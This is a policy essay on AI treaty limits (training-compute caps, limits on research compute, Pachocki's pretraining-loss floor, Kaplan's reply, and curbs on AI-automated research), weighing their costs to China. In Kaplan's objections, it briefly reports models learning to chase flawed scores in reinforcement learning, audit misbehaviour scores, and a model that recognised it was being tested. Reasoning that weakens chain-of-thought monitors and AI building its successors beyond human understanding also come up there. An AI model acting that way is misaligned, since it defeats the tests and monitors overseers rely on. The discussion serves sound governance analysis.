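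MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists, and by then it may be too late. The agreement limits training compute instead because developers know it before training starts, it roughly tracks capability, and outsiders can check it.

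MIRI says "nobody knows" how much training compute is dangerous. Researchers can predict fairly well how compute improves a model's skill at predicting text, as long as algorithms and data stay the same. But they can't predict from that skill how well the model will do practical work such as AI research. MIRI calls its own cap of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this is too little compute to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins.

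MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. It also thought the best models of 2025 were perhaps close to some dangerous abilities, including automated AI research, and expected methods to improve in the year or two before a treaty could take effect. It therefore chose a cap slightly below the compute used to train the near-frontier models of the time. Limits below the existing maximum have precedents, such as the naval treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

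Not knowing how much training compute is dangerous is a reason for caution, but it doesn't favor a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP over one of 10²³ or 10²⁵. The argument also persuades only people who believe there is a point beyond which training becomes dangerous. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary technology would mainly see the model upgrades it would lose, and MIRI has no measurement to show that this expectation is wrong.

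### Thresholds in existing law

At least four laws and regulations have set compute thresholds like these without banning training runs above them. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and it gives their developers extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration later dropped (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

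*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a more modest use of training compute, as a first filter for deciding which developers must notify regulators and which models need testing. Regulators would then use the test results to guide any further measures.

Filters and bans also need different adjustments over time. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise such thresholds over time. Raising the threshold makes sense for a filter, because officials have limited time and want to spend it on the newest models. A ban is supposed to keep a certain level of capability out of reach. As methods improve, developers can reach that level with less compute, so the ban's threshold would have to be lowered.

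The existing thresholds are a poor guide to where to set a ban. Setting them too low only gives some developers unnecessary paperwork, but setting a ban too low deprives a country of models it wanted.

### Where recent models fall

The best evidence on American models comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining progress on December 4, 2026. It disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Many took considerably less. Outsiders had generally guessed higher.

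backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov stresses the word "most", which leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. Nesov revised earlier guesses downward after the disclosure, so these deserve wide error margins.

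| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3 × 10²⁴ | Estimate used by Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4 × 10²⁴ | Estimate used by Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | United States | 5 × 10²⁴ | Estimate used by Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | China | 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 6*ND*, assuming 16 to 50 trillion tokens |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | United States | Below 10²⁶ | Anthropic |
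| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's guess |

The estimate of Kimi K3's training compute depends on an assumed number of training tokens, but the model would need an implausible amount of training text to come near 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chinese developers' models reached a trillion parameters in the second quarter of 2026 and three trillion soon afterward, and ByteDance is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion, according to 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis. If a 10-trillion-parameter ByteDance model used the same fraction of its parameters per token as K3 does, training it would take about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so it could train on 44 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁶ FLOP.

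### What each cap would take away

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, China could no longer train a new general-purpose model even on the scale of 2024's DeepSeek-V3. A model of K3's size could be trained on only 1.6 trillion tokens, far too few to make good use of its parameters. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba could no longer build their main product lines the way they do now.

This cap would harm applications much less at first. The 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning job above uses less than 1/2,000 of the compute it allows. The 32-billion-parameter model fits too, although it would need approval under the MIRI draft. The separate limit on post-training would let a company train K3 on about 160 billion more tokens, enough to add a lot of recent or specialized text. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the model must generate many attempts to learn from. Existing models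 stay legal, so nearly all the cost would come from limits on future upgrades (*F*) and from inspection (*I*).

A cap on single training runs would give the state little in return, because it would free few chips for serving users. Chinese developers are short of chips. Moonshot's subscribers complained of tight usage limits when the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and 01Founder's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes research and inference competing for the same machines. But the largest training runs account for little of the shortage. By 01Founder's figures, Chinese users consumed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June. If a model of K3's size processed all of them, it would take about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Smaller models and stored results must make the true figure much lower, but even a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP would equal a 10²⁵ FLOP training run each day.

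Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, China could still train models like DeepSeek-R1, and could use better methods than DeepSeek had then. It probably could not train a successor to K3 on a normal amount of text, and ByteDance could not carry out its plan. The cap would hold back the laboratories that Beijing is proudest of. The main effect on factories would be slower improvement in the models they rent or download.

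A cap of 10²⁶ would burden China little for now, because no Chinese developer is known to have exceeded it. Chinese developers also need runs that large less than American ones do. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. At the rates of progress discussed below, matching a capability seven months later takes roughly a third to a half of the original compute. Chinese companies also have fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

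That could change within a few years. MIRI associates a 10²⁶ run with about 100,000 chips. 01Founder notes that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend chips. These are weaker than Nvidia's best, but runs of this size may now be within reach. A cap of 10²⁷ would constrain nobody today. If Nesov's guess is right, it might constrain Anthropic in 2027, and China would remain unconstrained for longer.

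| Cap (FLOP) | Most text for a model of K3's size | What China could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.6 trillion tokens | Train any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10²⁵ | 16 trillion tokens | Train larger successors to K3 |
| 10²⁶ | 160 trillion tokens | Match the largest American runs, once it has the chips |
| 10²⁷ | 1,600 trillion tokens | Nothing it is likely to attempt soon |

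Lower caps reduce the danger more. A 10²⁴ cap would stop every developer from training the much larger successors that people fear most, at least with current methods, and so reduce the risk of losing control of a new system. A 10²⁶ cap would reduce that risk far less, and a 10²⁷ cap would hardly reduce it for now. Even the 10²⁴ cap would do little about cyberattacks that use existing models, because those models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, limits on training are too late and governments must control inference as well.

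### How a fixed cap erodes

All these comparisons hold only for the methods of late 2026. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a developer who stays within a cap of *C* can build what would once have taken

$$C \times g^{t}$$

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from the history of language models that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues rely on that estimate. With it, a 10²⁴ cap would after three years admit the equivalent of

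$$10^{24} \times 3^{3} = 2.7 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A later estimate is about twice as fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They found gains of roughly sixfold a year. Now the same cap admits

$$10^{24} \times 6^{3} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

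If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a fixed cap becomes ten times looser in about 25 months. At sixfold a year, this takes 15 months. The cap in the MIRI draft has already loosened in this way. The draft took models from around August 2025 as its reference, and after sixteen months of progress at these rates, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what then took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap that was supposed to lie below DeepSeek-R1 would now probably allow a model as good as R1.

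Test results show the same drift. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, a score of 125.8. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025, would have been legal under a 10²⁵ cap, yet they score much higher, at 139.3 and 139.6. They also score slightly above GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described at its release in February 2025 as its largest model yet and which scores 137.2, though that difference is smaller than the margin of error.

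Average rates also hide sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute a sevenfold saving in compute to the transformer alone, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Another invention of that size would weaken a cap as much as about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

The erosion may be slower under a low cap, because many improvements save little compute in small training runs and a lot in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore miss part of the gains measured at the frontier. If their efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would allow the equivalent of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years.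 That is a much better result, but the cap would still lose most of its effect within a decade.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Developers under a new cap could train models on the outputs of the stronger models that the treaty left in use, so their first legal models might be better than the formula predicts.

Erosion of the cap benefits an application-focused state. Its companies keep getting better models without breaking the rule, and *F* is smaller than it first seems. But the cap exists to prevent these same improvements, so a fixed cap burdens China less each year largely because it restrains less.

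### High caps after Kaplan's disclosure

A cap of 10²⁶ is hard to defend after Kaplan's disclosure, because Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 releases under it without changing anything. The cap might seem an attractive compromise because legislators already use the number and it spares nearly everyone except a few American companies.

Caps on single training runs may become less effective. Kaplan judged that a developer who put no limit on the pace of its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but developers spend it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as on the run that produces a finished model.

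MIRI put the price of a 10²⁴ FLOP run at around a million dollars in 2025, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost on the order of $100 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One run at the cap would therefore use about 1% of that quarter's spending. Final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) too, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows. A cap on each run leaves the rest of the research and development compute available for finding better methods, which then weaken the cap.

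Nesov offers a partial defense. The most dangerous abilities may need the largest models, and those may well exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and developers have since cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A model as good as Fable 5 would still need 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a better one would need more. On these guesses, a 10²⁶ cap adopted now would hold developers near the level of mid-2026. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the equivalent of the planned 1.5 × 10²⁷ run would fit under the cap about eighteen months later.

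IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs misses some capable models, and that the company has recommended since June 2026 that duties begin at 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible. The recommendation covers testing and reporting, and Anthropic has not asked for a ban at 10²⁵.

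A high cap has the same weakness as the "shallow" treaties described earlier. China could accept a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP and lose almost nothing, but the other side would gain very little.

### Adding research limits, or lowering the cap

Defenders of caps can accept all this and reply that nobody sensible would use a fixed cap alone, as Scher and colleagues say themselves. Capability comes from both compute and methods, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress that comes from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%. A treaty that limits only one lets progress continue through the other, so the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods and allows its thresholds to change.

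Research limits help by reducing *g*, and small differences in *g* matter enormously over time. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent after 3 years | Equivalent after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10³¹ |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |

The ten-year figures in the first two rows shouldn't be taken literally, since progress at those rates would probably meet some obstacle. The lower rows are more useful. If research limits cut the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, the cap works well for three years but is weakened by a factor of nearly 60 after ten. A pause lasting decades, as MIRI wants, would therefore need to stop almost all research, while a treaty that only has to delay progress by a few years could work even if a good deal of research continued.

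The other remedy is to lower the cap. To hold capability steady for three years, negotiators would have to divide 10²⁴ by 27 or by 216, which gives 3.7 × 10²² or 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning would be legal under even the lower cap, but training the 32-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would become illegal within two years at the threefold rate, or within one at the sixfold rate. Its owner could in principle get the same quality with less compute, but only by using the best current methods, which a hospital group or a provincial software firm may not have.

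A lower cap is also harder to enforce. By Scher and colleagues' hardware figures, sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a training run of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in under four weeks and one of 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in three and a half days. The draft treaty doesn't require groups of chips that small to be kept in monitored facilities. To enforce the lowered cap, inspectors would have to inspect far more buildings, including those of businesses that use AI for ordinary purposes. The inspection burden, *I*, would then grow fastest for states focused on AI applications, which the cap was supposed to spare.

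Someone must also decide when to lower the cap. In the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once for security reasons, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. The vetoes protect China from a sudden loss, but they also mean that a cap that has begun to hurt one side may never be lowered. A schedule fixed in advance would avoid the vetoes, but negotiators would have to guess *g*. If they planned for threefold annual gains and the gains were sixfold, developers would have eight times the intended effective compute after three years.

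Neither remedy addresses secret methods. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and a company with better methods gets a better model from the same legal amount of compute. If research stopped on the day of signing, such an advantage could last for years, and Beijing would suspect that the Americans had kept one. The parties could share their methods. A proposal known as Plan A would make progress in algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit it. As backslashN observes, that theory looks much weaker when a frontier model may need under 10²⁶ FLOP. Publication would give everyone under the cap the same methods, but it would also help anyone training in secret.

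A low cap with strong research limits is therefore the version most likely to reduce the danger, and under it China would lose most of the upgrades that a fixed cap would have allowed. Much of that loss would come from the research limits.

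## Limits on research compute and on pretraining loss

A cap on training compute weakens as developers find better methods, and it doesn't stop them from looking. Two proposals from November 2026 would limit progress more directly. One would limit the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. The other would set a floor on pretraining loss for new base models. Companies could still serve as many users as they liked under either limit, so both seem to require little sacrifice from a state that mainly wants to spread AI.

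### Moving chips from research to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for limiting research compute. Dean and Larsen publish with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The paper illustrates the scheme by comparing a hypothetical AI company before and after the limit.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
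| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic reused for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit applies to the first two rows together, which fall from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed chips go to customers.

To make such figures believable, a company would first log every job on its chips. For a research job, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the code and data, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text is later used for training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

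The company would then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment. Capabilities compute covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. Spare chips and new racks that have not started work count as idle.

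The company would then publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, giving the split, its method, its estimated error and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. The report would also describe about 30 projects the company had classified as harmless, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used 10% of the compute in that category would have about a 96% chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used 1% would have a 26% chance, but would almost certainly appear within a year. Dean and Larsen want these reports to move quickly into a channel with real legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures.

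Finally, an independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because the limit would give companies a strong motive to get around it. They worry most about research run on outside computers and capabilities work labeled as something harmless, since neither requires an outright lie. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives.

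In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) adds that a company could do its research through another company's public model, and the work would look like ordinary customer traffic in that other company's records. An auditor therefore has to check the jobs in the log and confirm that no chips are missing from it.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported 20% might actually use 26%, which is 30% more research than the limit allows. That would still be a large cut from 66%. The 6% figure rests on argument, and nobody has yet tested it on a company trying to cheat.

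Some of the groundwork exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the division of compute as one of three public metrics and includes a snapshot of the company's figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company. A foreign government would probably want more than that before trusting the numbers.

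### What counts as capabilities research

How well the limit works depends on how it defines research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a narrower definition to one that counts everything an AI company does. The broad definition would be easy to judge and hard to evade, but the narrower one lets companies use the remaining compute for safety work and for giving the public access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

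Their definition leaves out narrow product development, narrow safety work, and jobs that use very little compute. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave out useful research. They consider it enough that experts would mostly agree on how to classify a job, and that restricting the listed activities would slow progress even after companies relabel what they can, though they don't claim to measure what speeds up AI.

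Product development is the hardest category to define for a state focused on applications. Tuning a model to read X-rays or fill in customs forms does little for AI research, but tuning one to write software for paying customers also gives the company's own researchers a better assistant, so that work could count as either product development or research.

Customer data raises a similar problem. Serving a user isn't research, but the conversation may later become training material, so Dean and Larsen count the traffic used that way toward the limit. After the reallocation, the company serves far more people and has far more conversations it could train on. The auditor would have to trace this data into later training runs, even when another model has paraphrased it.

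Dean and Larsen also count safety work that makes models more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes a better product. Counting such work closes a loophole but discourages some research that the agreement's supporters want.

China would probably care more about these boundaries than about the exact percentage. Westover and Sheffield suggest that regulators could drop the exemption for narrow product development if it proved too hard to judge. In the earlier invented example, the application-focused state used 20 of its 100 units for frontier research and 10 for other work, such as fine-tuning models for customers. A 20% limit on frontier research alone would not affect it. If the customer work counted too, the state would have to cut the combined 30 units to 20 and would lose about 2.8% of its value in that model.

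### How much progress would slow

In the blog version of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

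The slowdown depends on how closely progress follows research compute, which nobody knows well. Suppose the pace of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of research compute. The yearly gain in efficiency, *g*, would then fall to

$$g_{\text{new}} = g^{\sqrt{20/66}} \approx g^{0.55}$$

A sixfold yearly gain would become 2.7-fold, and a threefold gain would become 1.8-fold. A cap on training compute would then stay effective for much longer. After three years of 2.7-fold gains, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the equivalent of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a tenth of what it would allow with sixfold gains. The real slowdown could be smaller, because researchers with fewer chips would drop their least useful experiments first.

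Unlike an absolute limit, a percentage limit also allows more research compute as companies buy chips. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If a company's total compute quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has been doing, its research compute would return to its old level in about ten months.

Research limits still have an advantage over delaying training alone. Lifland warns that if companies postpone their large training runs but keep improving their methods, they build up a "software overhang" of unused improvements. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime.

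### What China would lose

There is little evidence on how Chinese developers divide their compute. Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands consumed most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote massive compute to next-generation research. The complaints about crowded machines at Moonshot are consistent with his account. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Zhipu separate final training runs from other research, so they don't show how much compute goes to customers.

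Lin's complaint may not hold for the whole industry. Alibaba has a huge cloud business to supply, whereas a start-up with few customers could use most of its chips for research. DeepSeek and others also publish their weights, so other companies' machines handle much of the serving of their models. Research could then take up a high share of such a developer's own compute even if it did little research. To treat the developer fairly, an agreement would have to count serving across the whole country, which would require inventorying many more chips.

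A state's loss depends heavily on how it actually splits its compute. In the earlier model, the application-focused state loses nothing under a 20% limit, while the frontier-focused state has to cut research from 65 units to 20 and loses about 38% of its value. But if the application-focused state actually uses 50 units for serving, 40 for research and 10 for other work, it would lose about 10% under the same limit, even after moving the freed chips to other uses.

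Some of that loss would be easier for China to bear than the model implies, because moving chips from research to serving users would immediately relieve its developers' shortage.

A limit on the share of compute used for research affects a country with few chips very differently from a limit on the amount. Suppose an American company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 660 for research, while a Chinese company has 100 and uses 40.

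| Rule | American research | Chinese research |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 660 | 40 |
| At most 20% of a company's compute | 200 | 20 |
| At most 200 units per company | 200 | 40 |
| A 70% cut for each company | 198 | 12 |

The percentage limit halves the Chinese company's research compute and leaves the American company with ten times as much for as long as its advantage in chips lasts, even though the percentage is the same for both. The limit of 200 units doesn't reduce the Chinese company's research compute today and lets it catch up as it gets more chips. China should therefore prefer a limit on the amount, while the United States has reason to prefer a percentage. A limit on the amount would also need to apply to whole countries or corporate groups, or companies would split up to avoid it.

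The same percentage error in an audit also leaves more compute unaccounted for at the larger company. A 6% error at the American company is 60 units, three times what the Chinese company could use for all its research under the percentage limit. Beijing would need a much smaller margin of error before it believed that the American side had slowed down.

China could also lose upgrades under a limit that applies only to American companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an advantage of slowing those companies that Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. China could easily lose more this way than from a limit on its own research.

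### Pachocki's proposal for a limit on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favors a limit that attaches to the base model itself. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the measure is perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. This corresponds to a loss of 0.69 with natural logarithms. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens need short codes. Pachocki thinks that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from this process, and that later training mainly harnesses it.

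On this view, loss gives early warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary tests. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities once loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One milestone would be a successor to today's monitors of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

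OpenAI is already close to that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analyzes the company's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If the recent pace continued, OpenAI's next models would enter the range two to four months after the unreleased one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is partly a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

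The main attraction of a pretraining loss floor for a treaty is that better pretraining methods do not loosen it. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can reach the floor with half the compute, but is still not allowed to go below it.

Pretraining loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so losses should be adjusted before they are compared across developers. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 240 for each. If one model splits the passage into 300 tokens, its loss is 0.8. If the other splits it into 400, its loss is 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignores this difference would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that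 the adjustment is easy. This is true for differences in tokens, because inspectors can divide by the number of characters instead.

Choosing the text would be harder. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, which a Chinese developer could hardly accept as the common standard. If developers could see the text in advance, they could train their models to do badly on it. Inspectors would therefore have to keep the text secret and run it through each country's unreleased base models. The inspection burden (*I*) would be large because inspectors would need access to some of a laboratory's most valuable property.

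### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing limits on it, which 机器之心 reports in detail.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some OpenAI models show how far the two measures can diverge.

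| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is Kaplan's strongest objection, and it rules out a treaty that limits only loss.

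The next objection is that developers could raise the measured loss at almost no expense. Training usually ends with a phase of ever smaller adjustments, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that phase, add other training goals, or use a method such as text diffusion, which does not simply predict the next token. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so they wouldn't complain. By contrast, a company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

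Kaplan's last objection is that a floor could make training more dangerous. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would use smaller ones and do much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for this stage, and with heavy optimization, a mistake in one scoring rule can teach a model to habitually chase the score. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with stronger bases misbehaved less. The misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

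Four models from one company are limited evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, which may be partly why it behaved better. Pachocki's opposite worry has some support, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch, and neither side has shown which risk is larger.

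Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, along with measures of AI's own part in research.

### Whether application developers would notice

They probably wouldn't notice much for the first few years. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Yet businesses that rented OpenAI's models saw enormous progress over the same period, as chatbots learned to reason through long problems and began to work as programming agents.

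A floor in Pachocki's range would be lower than the loss of every model that OpenAI has released, so today's services could continue and present uses lost (*P*) would be zero. Developers could also use better methods to reach the floor with smaller models, which would make the best legal base model steadily cheaper for factories and hospitals to run. Reinforcement learning would keep improving the model's practical skills.

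The disadvantage to China would come later and fall mainly on its leading laboratories. Once American and Chinese companies had both reached the floor, they would compete through reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of chips, and the United States has more chips. But the floor would stop the leading American companies from lowering their pretraining loss further while Chinese base models caught up, and Washington would see that as a concession. Outsiders cannot say how long catching up would take, because there are no Chinese loss figures on a common test.

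Kaplan's first objection rests on the same point that reassures application developers. If reinforcement learning can turn an unchanged base model into a much better programmer, it can also turn it into a much better hacker or AI researcher. A floor on loss would slow only the progress that comes from better base models.

A limit on research compute covers much of what a floor on pretraining loss misses, because reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable counts toward the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers a limit on research compute because a floor on loss lets better methods accumulate until someone steals them or the agreement ends. Combining the two would restrain AI development more than either alone, but it would also take away most of the reinforcement learning that makes a floor easy for application developers to accept.

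## Restrictions on AI doing AI research

A limit on research compute restricts how many chips a laboratory can use for experiments, but the laboratory can still find ways to learn more from each chip. AI systems increasingly help with this, and a restraint term could restrict that use of AI directly. Factories and hospitals don't do AI research, so a state focused on applications might expect to lose little from such a term.

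### Degrees of automation

AI research runs in a cycle. A researcher has an idea for improving a model, writes code to test it, runs an experiment, interprets the result and decides what to try next. AI can take over varying amounts of this work.

1. AI writes code. People plan the experiments, run them and judge the results.
2. AI runs experiments. A person asks for a comparison of two methods, and an agent writes the code, starts the jobs, repairs whatever crashes and reports the outcome.
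3. AI chooses experiments. People set a goal, such as cheaper training on mathematics, and the agent decides what to test.
4. The whole loop runs without people. AI sets the goals, does the experiments and puts the improvements into a new model, which then takes over the work.

AI coding is already routine. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code, according to CFR, a US think tank. These figures are a poor measure of research, since an important idea may need only ten lines of code.

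It is harder to say when the loop has closed. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. A weaker milestone, "adequacy", is reached when progress would continue at all without those staff. Cotra admits that the 25% threshold is arbitrary. It would also be awkward to verify, because the obvious test is to let AI do the research without the staff, which a ban would forbid.

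### Why the closed loop is different

Some people who welcome AI as a research assistant fear AI that does AI research without humans. For example, Anthropic relies heavily on AI for its own research, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in November that models may soon be able to build their successors without human intervention or understanding (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

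Part of the fear is about speed. While people make the decisions, research can't go much faster than they can think. If human decisions take up a share *h* of each research cycle, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

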